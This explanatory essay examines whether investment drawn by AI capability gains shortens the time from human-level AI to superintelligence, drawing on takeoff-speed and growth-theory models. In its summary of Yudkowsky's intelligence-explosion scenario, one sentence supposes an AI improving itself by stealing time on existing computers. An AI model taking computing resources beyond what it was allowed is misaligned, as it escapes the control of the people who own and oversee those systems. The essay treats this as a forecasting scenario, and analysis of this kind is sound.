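# How gains in AI capability attract investment, and whether this shortens the time from human-level to superhuman AI

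## The proposed feedback and the interval it might shorten

Investment feedback is a proposed loop in which better artificial intelligence (AI) raises the returns that investors earn, or expect to earn, from AI, so they spend more on improving it, which produces better AI. The loop could matter most as AI approaches human ability, because customers might then pay for AI what they now pay professionals. A surge of investment at that point might shorten the time between AI that matches people and AI that far surpasses them.

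The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the idea in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He wrote that once AI reaches human level, the value of improving it further would seem to "skyrocket, causing funding to increase", and that superintelligence would soon follow. A few lines earlier he described a different loop, in which AIs help to build better AIs. The two loops are easy to confuse, but they may differ greatly in strength and speed.

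### One turn of the loop

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that an AI chip costs about $2 an hour to run but could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour if it could do a knowledge worker's job. Anyone who could buy chips on those terms would want more of them, and the article predicts that investment will rise from hundreds of billions of dollars to trillions. The margin would eventually shrink. According to the article, once everyone has the equivalent of a hundred experts checking every small decision, another chip might earn less than it costs.

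Researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy mentions two sources of money for AI companies: revenue from their products, and outside funds attracted by an impressive demonstration. Companies can reinvest revenue only after a product sells, but outside investors can provide money years earlier based on a forecast, and can withdraw it if the forecast worsens.

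Companies then spend the money on chips and researchers. Spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the chips inside them, is called capital expenditure. The lead time is the delay between committing the money and being able to use what it buys. For new chip factories, this delay lasts years.

The last link, from chips and researchers to better AI, needs a unit of measurement. The usual one is effective compute: computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a company doubles its chips while its researchers find a method that gets the same result from a third of the calculation. Its effective compute has risen sixfold. The Open Philanthropy report breaks the quantity down further for the largest training run, the long calculation that produces a model:

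effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

These quantities grow so much that people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The report's best guess is that AI that can do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that can do a fifth of them, a difference of four orders of magnitude. Davidson thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

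Only the last factor in the formula is an amount of money, but money also pays for the research that raises the other two. Elasticity measures how strongly they respond. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. From past data, some of which he calls shaky, Davidson estimates that each 1% added to cumulative spending on software research made software about 1.25% more efficient, an elasticity of 1.25. At that elasticity, if cumulative spending grows by 25% in a year, software becomes about 31% more efficient.

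Even with an elasticity above one, progress slows if researchers spend the same sum every year, because each year adds a smaller percentage to the running total. Keeping up the pace takes ever more effort, a tendency that economists call diminishing returns to research. This is the main obstacle that any feedback in AI has to overcome.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model from a research group that studies AI trends, includes the full feedback loop. In the model, investment adds to effective compute, which determines how many work tasks AI can automate. Automation raises economic output, and part of that output goes back into AI.

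### Where the interval starts and stops

Here, human-level AI means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at essentially all of those tasks. The interval is the calendar time between the two.

Definitions of superintelligence vary. Bostrom's 1998 definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, is close to the one used here. 80,000 Hours uses a slightly less demanding definition, AI more capable than humans at basically every cognitive task. Bostrom also describes "weak superintelligence", a mind with about the abilities of a human brain that runs much faster, and he thought a few doublings of processor speed would be enough to produce it. An author who counts such a mind as superintelligent will report a shorter interval from the same facts.

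"Takeoff" refers to a period of rapid AI progress around human level, but authors define its start differently. Bostrom starts it at human level. The Open Philanthropy report starts it when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends it at 100%, which is roughly where Bostrom starts. So the two periods hardly overlap.

Davidson's median estimate for the period he defined was three years. When he counted only the tasks involved in AI research and development, his median was five years, because he expected AI to reach the 20% mark earlier there than in the wider economy. His best guess for the interval from human-level AI to superintelligence, which neither of those figures measures, was less than a year.

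Investment can make human-level AI arrive sooner without shortening the time from there to superintelligence. Suppose that without a surge of investment, human-level AI would arrive in 2036 and superintelligence in 2038. If a surge moves those dates to 2032 and 2034, both arrive four years sooner, but the interval is still two years. Investment shortens the interval only if it speeds up progress after human-level AI.

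The timing of the surge therefore matters. In Davidson's simulation, investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, which is well below human level. On that assumption, much of the new money would go into reaching human-level AI earlier. Investors would still have a reason to keep spending afterwards. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, argues that AI able to replace human workers fully would bring returns on the scale of the whole economy, and superintelligence on the scale of a much bigger future one. But this incentive doesn't mean that investors could spend much more, or increase their spending quickly.

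### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom returned to the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, this time with a formula. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary that accompanied an online reading group the same year, gives it as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines apply to making a system smarter. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If effort triples while recalcitrance rises by half, intelligence grows twice as fast, but if both triple, the growth rate stays the same. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) points out that Bostrom supplied no units for any of the three quantities. The formula is therefore better for distinguishing causes than for calculating dates.

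Bostrom sorted the possible transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He didn't rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought a fast or moderate one was likely, partly because he expected optimization power to increase in two stages. It would rise first as human-level AI attracted interest and investment, and again after what he called the crossover, the point beyond which the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions.

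Benthall's notation shows where each stage enters. He writes optimization power as αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, αI is the effort the system itself contributes, and β is the effort from outside, such as a team of researchers. The rate of improvement is then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / R

with R for recalcitrance. Benthall treats β as a constant. Investment feedback amounts to the claim that β is no constant, because outsiders put in more as I rises. The help that AI gives to its own improvement is the αI term. Both raise the numerator, and neither guarantees an explosion, since recalcitrance may rise too.

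Whether investment feedback can operate also depends on the speed of the takeoff. A company might rent existing chips within days, but it could not raise capital and build a data centre in that time. In a fast takeoff, nearly all the investment that affected the outcome would therefore have been made beforehand. In a moderate or slow takeoff, new investment made in response to human-level AI has time to affect the outcome.

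### The money loop and the research loop

Investment feedback occurs when a product's success funds work on a better one. For example, a phone maker whose new camera sells well might spend the profits on engineers and laboratories, and build a better camera the next year. The first camera helps only by bringing in money, since the engineers don't use it to design its successor.

*Superintelligence 6* gives the example of a search engine. Suppose Google makes searching 10% faster, and its own staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. This speedup requires no extra money, because the staff use the product in their work on improving it. The effect is tiny because searching is a tiny part of their job, but it would be large if the product did most of their work. In AI, this is the research-automation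 feedback, in which better AI does more of the research that leads to still better AI, even with spending held fixed.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a technological feedback loop between fields of research alongside an economic loop "in which higher output finances further research". In this model, if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns, progress keeps speeding up without growth in inputs from outside the loops.

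A simple identity shows how the loops combine. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes the AI labour available for research (L) as the compute devoted to the task (C) times the efficiency of the AI that runs on it (A), or L = C × A. Suppose a company can run a million AI researchers. If investors pay for twice the compute, it can run two million. If research instead doubles the AI's efficiency, it can run two million on the chips it already has. If both happen, it can run four million.

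AI is already helping to develop AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed by itself, with at most broad human supervision, grew from 1% to 26%. They judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

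The loops also run at different speeds. Chan and colleagues note that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually waits on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Ord calls the time the research loop takes to complete one cycle its generation time, and shows that it limits how explosive growth can become. If the interval lasts a year, the research loop might complete many cycles, while the part of the investment loop that runs through new factories might not complete one. Davidson's guess of less than a year is consistent with this. His main reason was that human-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, rather than that it would attract a flood of new money.

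Past investment would still shape the interval, because automated researchers need chips to run on. Chan and colleagues estimate that the compute a single leading developer has today could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's. Investors paid for those chips years before the arrival of AI that could use them this way. If spending froze on the day human-level AI arrived, the size of that workforce would still depend on what companies had bought by then.

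### A larger share or a larger income

Spending on AI can grow because people devote a larger share of their income to it or because their income grows. The share can't exceed 100%, but there is no such mathematical limit on income.

Suppose the world earns $100 trillion a year, about the figure in the Open Philanthropy report, and spends 1% of it on AI. Raising the share to 10% would multiply AI spending by ten. Raising it to 100% would multiply spending by ten again, but would leave no money for food. A rising share can therefore increase spending to less than 100 times its starting level. If the share stays at 10%, AI spending doubles each time the world's income doubles, however often that happens.

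Income normally grows too slowly to drive an investment surge. At 3% a year, the rate the report uses for a world without AI automation, income doubles in about 23 years. At 7%, it doubles in about ten. For income to drive a surge, AI would have to speed up economic growth itself. *GATE* includes this effect. In its model, automation gives people a reason to invest more in AI, and the larger economy gives them more income to invest.

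The share of the world's chips that developers can use for a training run is similarly limited. Developers have made training runs bigger partly by increasing this share. Davidson writes that this "can only go on for so long" in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on the main lessons of his research. In 2023 he estimated that the share going to the largest run could still rise by three to four orders of magnitude, but that by 2030 only one or two would remain. If companies make most of this increase before they reach human-level AI, little of it will be left to shorten the interval to superhuman AI.

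Revenue figures alone don't show whether AI companies are growing with the world economy or taking a larger share of it. 80,000 Hours estimates that leading AI companies have been increasing their revenue four- to fivefold a year, and their computing power three- to fourfold. The world economy grows by only a few percent a year, so nearly all of that revenue must come from customers who spend less on something else. Growth that seems to have no obvious limit from inside a company therefore depends on a rising share of world spending, and it will hit a ceiling unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

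## The argument that approaching human ability draws in money

For a surge of money to shorten the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, five premises have to hold:

1. The returns to improving AI rise as it nears human level.
2. Investors notice those returns and spend more.
3. Their money can buy things that AI developers need, such as chips and researchers.
4. Those inputs make progress faster.
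5. The extra money arrives during the interval and not before it.

If each of the argument's five premises had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three. The premises aren't really independent, though. Investors also act on the returns they expect, so a mistaken belief that AI is about to become far more profitable would draw in as much money as a correct one.

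### Nearly all of a job

Suppose a consultant needs ten hours to write a report, and AI takes over part of the work at negligible cost. If AI does half, the consultant can write twice as many reports in the same time. If AI does 90%, the consultant can write ten times as many, and at 99%, a hundred times as many. When AI does a fraction f of the work, each person's output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

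Going from 90% to 99% saves only 54 more minutes per report, but it adds ten times as much output as going from 0% to 90%. At 100% the formula no longer applies, because output then depends on how many chips the employer can run, not on the number of consultants. By this calculation, the return to improving AI rises steeply just before human level.

The consultant can spend the saved hours on other reports, but a taxi driver whose car drives itself for 99% of each trip still has to be there for the whole trip to handle the other 1%. The taxi company therefore saves nothing on wages until the car can complete whole trips alone, at which point it saves the driver's entire wage.

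Quality can produce a similar jump. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a job has ten tasks and AI does nine perfectly but the tenth at 10% of the proper quality, the result is worth 10% of what it should be. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the others, so firms may adopt AI for a whole bundle of tasks at once. A small technical improvement could then greatly increase demand for AI.

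However, the returns to improving AI may fall over some range before they rise. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find this in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, using a model of workflows in which AI carries out several neighbouring steps in a row.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the weak-link reasoning to the whole economy. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that economic growth won't accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

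However, there is a good case that firms gain even from AI that can't do a whole job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10%. Gans (2026), in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, explains how this could be profitable. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can give more care to strategy, so the service gets better as well as cheaper, and the remaining tasks become more valuable. Gans adds that this depends on demand. If clients don't want more legal work, firms may need fewer lawyers, but they still gain from the AI.

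Such gains can also grow over time. Using US data, Jones and Tonetti estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. A firm that automates a task therefore gets a bigger advantage from it each year, even if people still do everything else.

Reaching 100% may also cost too much. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run, and not just a stage on the way to full automation. The reason is scaling laws, which describe how an AI system's performance regularly changes with the resources put into it. If each tenfold increase in computing power halved the error rate, cutting errors from 8% to 4% would take ten times the computing power, and cutting them to 1% would take a thousand times. A firm that can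 pay someone to catch the last few errors would stop long before that.

These arguments are compatible, since automating the last few percent of a job can be worth a great deal and also cost a great deal. Investors care about the difference between the two. The cost should weigh less on a developer of general-purpose AI than on a firm automating one task of its own, because the developer can spread it over every job the system can do. So returns probably rise as AI approaches human level. But less capable systems also earn returns, and if partly automating work already pays well, investors have a reason to invest early.

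### Whether investors notice

Bostrom's expectation that human-level AI would attract investment is plausible if people can see its new abilities and sellers can make money from them.

Some technologies can do little until they are finished. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps debates about AI risk, calls this "missing gears". Its example is whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular brain. A project that was 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of the abilities of a finished emulation, so its backers would get little warning before it succeeded.

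In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Brian Tomasik doubts Bostrom's suggestion that an AI system's improvement might go unnoticed until the system passes some threshold. He points out that developers constantly watch performance figures, and that companies turn even modest gains into products because a modest gain may be enough to win a market. He therefore expects society to react to AI step by step as it improves.

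Visible ability doesn't guarantee profit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that regulation could keep capable systems from earning much. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell it, so AI that designed one in an hour would add little revenue. He also noted that sellers' income can be far smaller than the value they create. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20, a company with no rivals might charge nearly $20, but competition among several companies with equally good AI would push the price towards $2. Customers would keep most of the gain, and investors would have less reason to invest more.

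For these reasons, investors might respond less than the value of the work suggests, but it doesn't follow that they wouldn't respond at all. They already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI that falls short of human level, so they evidently don't need to see human-level AI before investing.

### What extra money could buy

Bostrom thought hardware might be the easiest thing to add, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more. If demand for AI pushed up chip prices, manufacturers would have a reason to expand.

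Katja Grace, who ran the reading group and wrote *Superintelligence 6*, objected that developers would already have used any gain that was so easy to get. She asked why the first human-level AI would be running on only a little hardware if more was cheap and helpful. She made the same point about Bostrom's suggestion that a human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the internet, because she expected AI to have read most of it before it reached human level. She was right about the reading, since developers trained language models on vast amounts of internet text while the models were still far from human level.

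AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, makes the same argument about hardware in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI with broadly human abilities). The group reasons that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers will be using extremely large amounts of it by the time they reach any given level of performance.

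A participant in the reading group suggested two ways around the objection. First, AI might suddenly become able to use a resource that was useless to it before, as when a child learns to read, though the participant admitted that something would have to explain the sudden change. Second, human-level AI might earn the money for its own hardware. That could transform a project run by nine people in a basement, but it would matter much less to one that already had government backing.

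Grace's objection is also limited because more chips become worth buying when AI becomes more valuable. Developers buy chips until another one would bring in less than it costs. If a chip costs $2 an hour and another one would bring in $1.90, a developer won't buy it. If better AI raises the $1.90 to $20, the same developer will want many more chips, even though it hadn't missed any profitable purchases before. So the objection is strongest if developers expected the rise and bought chips in advance. Otherwise, they could still have many more to buy.

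Tomasik guessed that funding might grow tenfold, or perhaps 50-fold in an arms race like the Cold War. He wasn't sure that even 50 times the hardware would matter much, since it would mean having 50 human-level AIs instead of one. That is true if developers use the hardware to run copies, but they could instead use it for a larger training run, where a 50-fold increase would add about 1.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

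Researchers are harder to hire quickly. Tomasik doubted that there would be enough AI specialists to recruit, and thought that mathematically minded people from other fields would need years of experience before they had new ideas at the frontier. This shortage is a stronger objection before human-level AI than after it. Once AI can do a researcher's job, the limit is how many chips a company can get to run it on, and how soon, given construction delays.

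### Whether the inputs bring progress

Grace accepted that more effort would go into AI if people became very interested in it, but she objected mainly to the conclusion Bostrom drew from this. In his account, outside interest makes a project grow until it reaches the crossover, where it drives most of its own improvement, and it then quickly reaches superintelligence. Grace replied that the effort going into all sorts of projects increases all the time, yet none of them comes to rival the rest of the world as a source of its own improvement. For AI to be different, either the increase in effort would have to be unusually large or the crossover unusually close. Bostrom gave no figures for either.

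She also looked for evidence on how much funding speeds up a technology in general, and picked renewable energy before she knew what she would find. Government funding in the rich countries of the OECD rose steeply around the time of the 1979 oil crisis. The measures of technical progress she found showed surprisingly little response, and some were almost straight lines, whereas progress should have visibly sped up if money had a strong and prompt effect.

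This was a quick check, and Grace said she had looked no further. Research may take a decade or more to affect a wind turbine's performance, and government budgets leave out private money. Another participant pointed to genome sequencing as a contrasting case. Several alternative techniques were available when the Human Genome Project increased funding, and costs then fell quickly. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the contrast suggests that money helps most when researchers already have promising ideas they can't afford to try.

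Grace's objection counts against the claim that investment would carry a project all the way to runaway self-improvement. But nothing in her argument makes it unlikely that a surge of investment would have a much smaller effect, such as cutting the interval between human-level and superhuman AI from three years to two.

Tomasik was more optimistic about funding here than in his reply to Bostrom. He suspected that AI research could go at least ten times as fast with 10 to 50 times the funding. If the speedup is exactly ten, the elasticity of research speed with respect to funding is between about 0.6 and 1. At 0.6, doubling the funding would make research about 1.5 times as fast. He gave no data for this guess, and it fits poorly with his doubt that 50 times the hardware would matter.

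The most systematic early treatment of the problem was Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). It examines the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further AI improves when its own intellectual work goes into larger, faster or better-designed AI. Yudkowsky introduced the idea by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above one, and dies away if k is below one.

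In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as fission products decayed, and k would have been below one without them. If the neutrons released immediately had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the reactor as an illustration and not as evidence about AI, but it shows how much Ord's generation time can matter even when the return is the same.

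He then described three scenarios for AI, which have quite different implications for investors.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log(w), and reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing. If w is 1,000, for example, the gain is 6.908, using natural logarithms. Adding that to the original work raises the next gain only to 6.915, and another round gives 6.915 again. Yudkowsky imagines that faster chips would then accomplish so little that Intel would have no reason to build new factories. The investment feedback would stop along with the research.

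In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one, as he suggests it has been for the world economy. AI gradually does more of the world's intellectual work, but for a long time its progress comes mainly from the rest of the economy's contributions. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.

In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above one even over short periods. AI improves itself by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

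Investment feedback therefore matters most in the middle scenario, where returns on reinvestment are high enough to keep investors interested but not so high and fast that AI no longer needs them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines a narrower version of Yudkowsky's question, whether AI that can run the whole process of AI research would set off a runaway loop.

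### When the money arrives

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that AI would draw heavy investment well before the most powerful systems existed, because someone would build very powerful and valuable AI first. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that could transform the world, and to earn enormous profits for those six months. The same reasoning applies to the AI before that one. On this view, AI would not suddenly go from being neglected to being worth trillions.

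To make his view testable, Christiano said he expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. That would give investors several years of obvious economic effects to respond to. He didn't expect progress to stay slow, and *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists both him and Yudkowsky as expecting an intelligence explosion. Unlike Christiano, Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump in ability to come first.

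AI Impacts gives a more general reason to expect money to come early. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets go faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who can only reach 100 metres per second already have a reason to aim for 500, and they will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to get there. When they succeed, bullet speed may jump, but value for money barely changes because the manufacturers have spent so much more to reach it. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also applies only if manufacturers can see the threshold coming.

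The group doubts that human level is such a threshold, because people differ in skill and AI's ability relative to theirs varies by task, so it would overtake them at many different times. Tomasik likewise expected AI's "Sputnik moments", the shocks that set off a rush of spending, to come well before human level, since companies and armed forces wouldn't ignore AI that was nearly as capable as a person. In Open Philanthropy's simulation, the surge in spending also starts long before human level.

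Yudkowsky didn't accept Christiano's account. He replied that there will always be a slightly worse system before the decisive one, but it may not have produced the exciting result that persuades a company's board to put $100 million into scaling up. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. If AI crosses a threshold like that, large investments might come only afterwards, and in the scenarios he had in mind, little time would then remain to spend the money.

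Christiano agreed that the pattern of spending would be evidence about which of them was right. He expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, but said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending on research and development rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. A jump like that just as AI reached human level would also do the most to shorten the time from there to superhuman AI.

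The money already going into AI supports Christiano and Tomasik's view of the timing. That doesn't refute the investment argument, because spending that starts early may keep growing afterwards. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose superintelligence takes three orders of magnitude more effective compute than human-level AI, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year. Superintelligence would then arrive three years after human-level AI. If reaching human level triggers spending that raises growth to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, the interval falls to two years.

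Now suppose the surge comes earlier and lifts growth to 1.5 until AI reaches human level, which is also three orders of magnitude away at the start. What happens after that depends on how much room for expansion is left.

| Illustrative case | Human-level AI | Growth afterwards (orders of magnitude a year) | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surge | Year 3 | 1 | Year 6 | 3 years |
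| Surge begins at human level | Year 3 | 1.5 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| Early surge, then ordinary growth | Year 2 | 1 | Year 5 | 3 years |
| Early surge, then little room to expand | Year 2 | 0.5 | Year 8 | 6 years |

Superintelligence arrives in year 5 whether the surge begins at human level or comes early and gives way to ordinary growth, but only the surge at human level shortens the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. In the last case, growth falls to half its ordinary rate after an early surge because investors have already bought most of what they could, and the interval doubles. Compared with no surge, human-level AI comes a year sooner and superintelligence two years later. Growth could halve if, for instance, half of it had come from rising budgets and budgets then stopped rising.

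The example leaves out any help that AI gives to its own development, which could raise growth in every row. It also assumes that new money speeds up progress immediately. If the surge at human level took a year to have any effect, the interval would be two years and four months instead of two years.

Investment shortens the interval through larger training runs only if spending rises during the interval. A developer that spends the same amount on training runs every year gets no growth in effective compute from its budget, however large that amount is. A one-time tenfold increase in spending adds one order of magnitude. If it took effect when AI reached human level, it would cut the interval from three years to two. If it came earlier, it would bring human-level AI forward by a year and leave the interval at three years.

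## What growth theory says about when the feedback sustains itself

Larger training runs shorten the time from human-level to superhuman AI only if spending on them keeps rising. AI might fund that rise by making the world richer. Growth theory, the branch of economics that tries to explain why output keeps rising over decades, studies this kind of feedback loop. Its models of AI have a threshold above which progress shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it keeps speeding up without growth in any input from outside the loop. Below the threshold, the feedback still adds to progress, but each round adds less than the one before.

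### Research that gets harder

Most recent models start from an equation that Jones proposed in 1995. For a single technology, Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most one, and it is lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

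Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ / A^β, which falls as A rises. If λ and β both equal one, a fixed staff that takes a year to double the technology will take two years to double it again and four years to double it a third time.

AI can change this by adding to the research workforce. If AI does all the research and A measures its efficiency, L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

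Davidson's 2023 estimate of the return for software was 1.25. At that return, if λ is one and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. At a return of 0.8, the first three doublings take 12, 14.3 and 17 months. In the first case, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. The date on which efficiency becomes infinite is called a singularity.

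Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, so the equation must stop describing reality by the date of the singularity. The singularity is also partly a product of the equation's form. Ord shows that any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity if the exponents stay constant, but that a loop whose generation time can't shrink towards zero may keep accelerating without reaching one.

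Researchers don't know whether the return for software is above or below one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates. Their central figures range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and their uncertainty ranges run from 0.4 to 4. With the return this close to the threshold, even a modest contribution from money could be enough to make the feedback sustain itself.

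### Letting output pay for the machines

An ordinary economy already contains an investment loop, in which some output is spent on machines that produce more output. This doesn't lead to runaway growth, because each extra machine adds less when there are no extra workers to use it. AI could remove this limit by making it possible to increase labour through investment.

The 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues has four kinds of work: software research, hardware research, research in the rest of the economy, and the production of goods and services. AI does some share of the tasks in each. To find the threshold, imagine that the effective AI workforce grows by 1% and follow the effects round the loops. If they eventually add more than another 1% to that workforce, growth is explosive. The condition comes to

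f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_Y + f_G/(s × β_G) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one kind of work, and each β measures how strongly returns diminish in one kind of research.

- **f_S/β_S** is the software loop. A 1% larger AI workforce raises software research effort by f_S percent, and dividing by β_S gives the resulting gain in software efficiency.
- **f_H/β_H** is the same loop for hardware, where research gives more computation per dollar.
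- **f_Y** is the loop through production. AI workers raise output, and because investment in the model is proportional to output, purchases of chips rise by the same percentage.
- **f_G/(s × β_G)** covers research in the rest of the economy, which makes everyone more productive and so also pays for more chips. The letter s stands for labour's share of income. Dividing by it allows for the other machines and buildings that a richer economy accumulates, which raise output further.

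Davidson and colleagues take β to be about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. The hardware figure is low because chips have improved much faster than research effort has grown. Each 1% increase in research effort has come with about a 5% improvement in hardware, but only about a third of a percent increase in productivity across the economy.

If AI does a share f of hardware research and nothing else, the condition is f/0.2 > 1, so the threshold is 20%. If AI also does the same share of software research, the sum is f × (1 + 5), and the threshold falls to about 17%. With the same share everywhere and a labour share of 60%, the sum is f × (1 + 5 + 1 + 0.54) = 7.54f, and the threshold is about 13%. It rounds to 13% for any labour share between 50% and 70%.

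| Share of tasks that AI does | Software research | Hardware research | Production | Other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% everywhere | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 16.7% in software and hardware research | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% in hardware research only | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

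The columns for production and other research show the investment feedback. If automation is equal everywhere, production and other research together contribute about a fifth of what the loop needs to sustain itself, and hardware research contributes two-thirds. The hardware loop also needs money, because better chips help only when somebody buys them, but it can run without growing budgets.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short column about the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a production task. The values above give a ratio of five. The column also reports that growth rises steeply before the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks everywhere would double the economy's steady growth rate, and automating five more percentage points would make growth explosive.

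### Six years to a singularity

Davidson and colleagues simulate the case in the last row of the table. In that case, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and other inputs follow recent trends in AI progress. The model reaches a singularity within six years.

Full automation of software research alone brings the sum to the threshold of 1, because β for software is about 1. The excess comes from the 5% automation elsewhere, mostly in hardware research. If β for software is 0.83, the chess estimate, the sum is still 1.16. If it is 0.4, the bottom of the published ranges, the sum is 0.73 and there is no explosion. Davidson and colleagues also warn that if the loops are only slightly above the threshold, output may take many decades to explode.

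The six years start when AI takes over software research, which could happen well before human-level AI. They end when output becomes infinite, presumably long after superintelligence arrives, so they aren't an estimate of the interval between human-level and superhuman AI. Human-level AI could do far more than 5% of the work outside software. If it did half of all tasks everywhere, the sum would be nearly four times the threshold. On this model, then, the feedback becomes self-sustaining long before human-level AI, and the length of the interval depends on how fast the feedback operates.

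*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion using a different model. In that model, the loop becomes self-amplifying at a stability boundary that doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence.

### When the remaining tasks hold everything up

A threshold of 13% seems suspiciously low, since machines took over much more than 13% of the work that people did two centuries ago. It is low mainly because Davidson and colleagues assume that tasks combine in the Cobb–Douglas form, in which plenty of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. If AI does 13% of research tasks, every tenfold increase in the AI workforce multiplies research output by 10^0.13, or about 1.35, however large that workforce already is.

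In practice, weak links get in the way. Economists describe how much they matter with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Cobb–Douglas sets σ to one. Below one, the tasks that only people can do put a ceiling on output. In Tadepalli's model, AI that does a share α of research tasks can multiply research output by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

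however many copies run. Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61, taken from *GATE*. At that value, automating 13% of tasks can raise research output by at most 43%. Automating half of them allows a sixfold increase, and automating 90% allows one of about 370-fold.

The loop can therefore accelerate only if AI keeps taking over new tasks. Tadepalli turns this into two conditions, and exceeding one can't make up for falling short of the other. Efficiency, the amount of work AI gets from each chip on tasks it can already do, has to rise fast enough to keep enlarging the AI workforce. Capability, the share of tasks AI can do at all, has to rise fast enough to keep lifting the ceiling.

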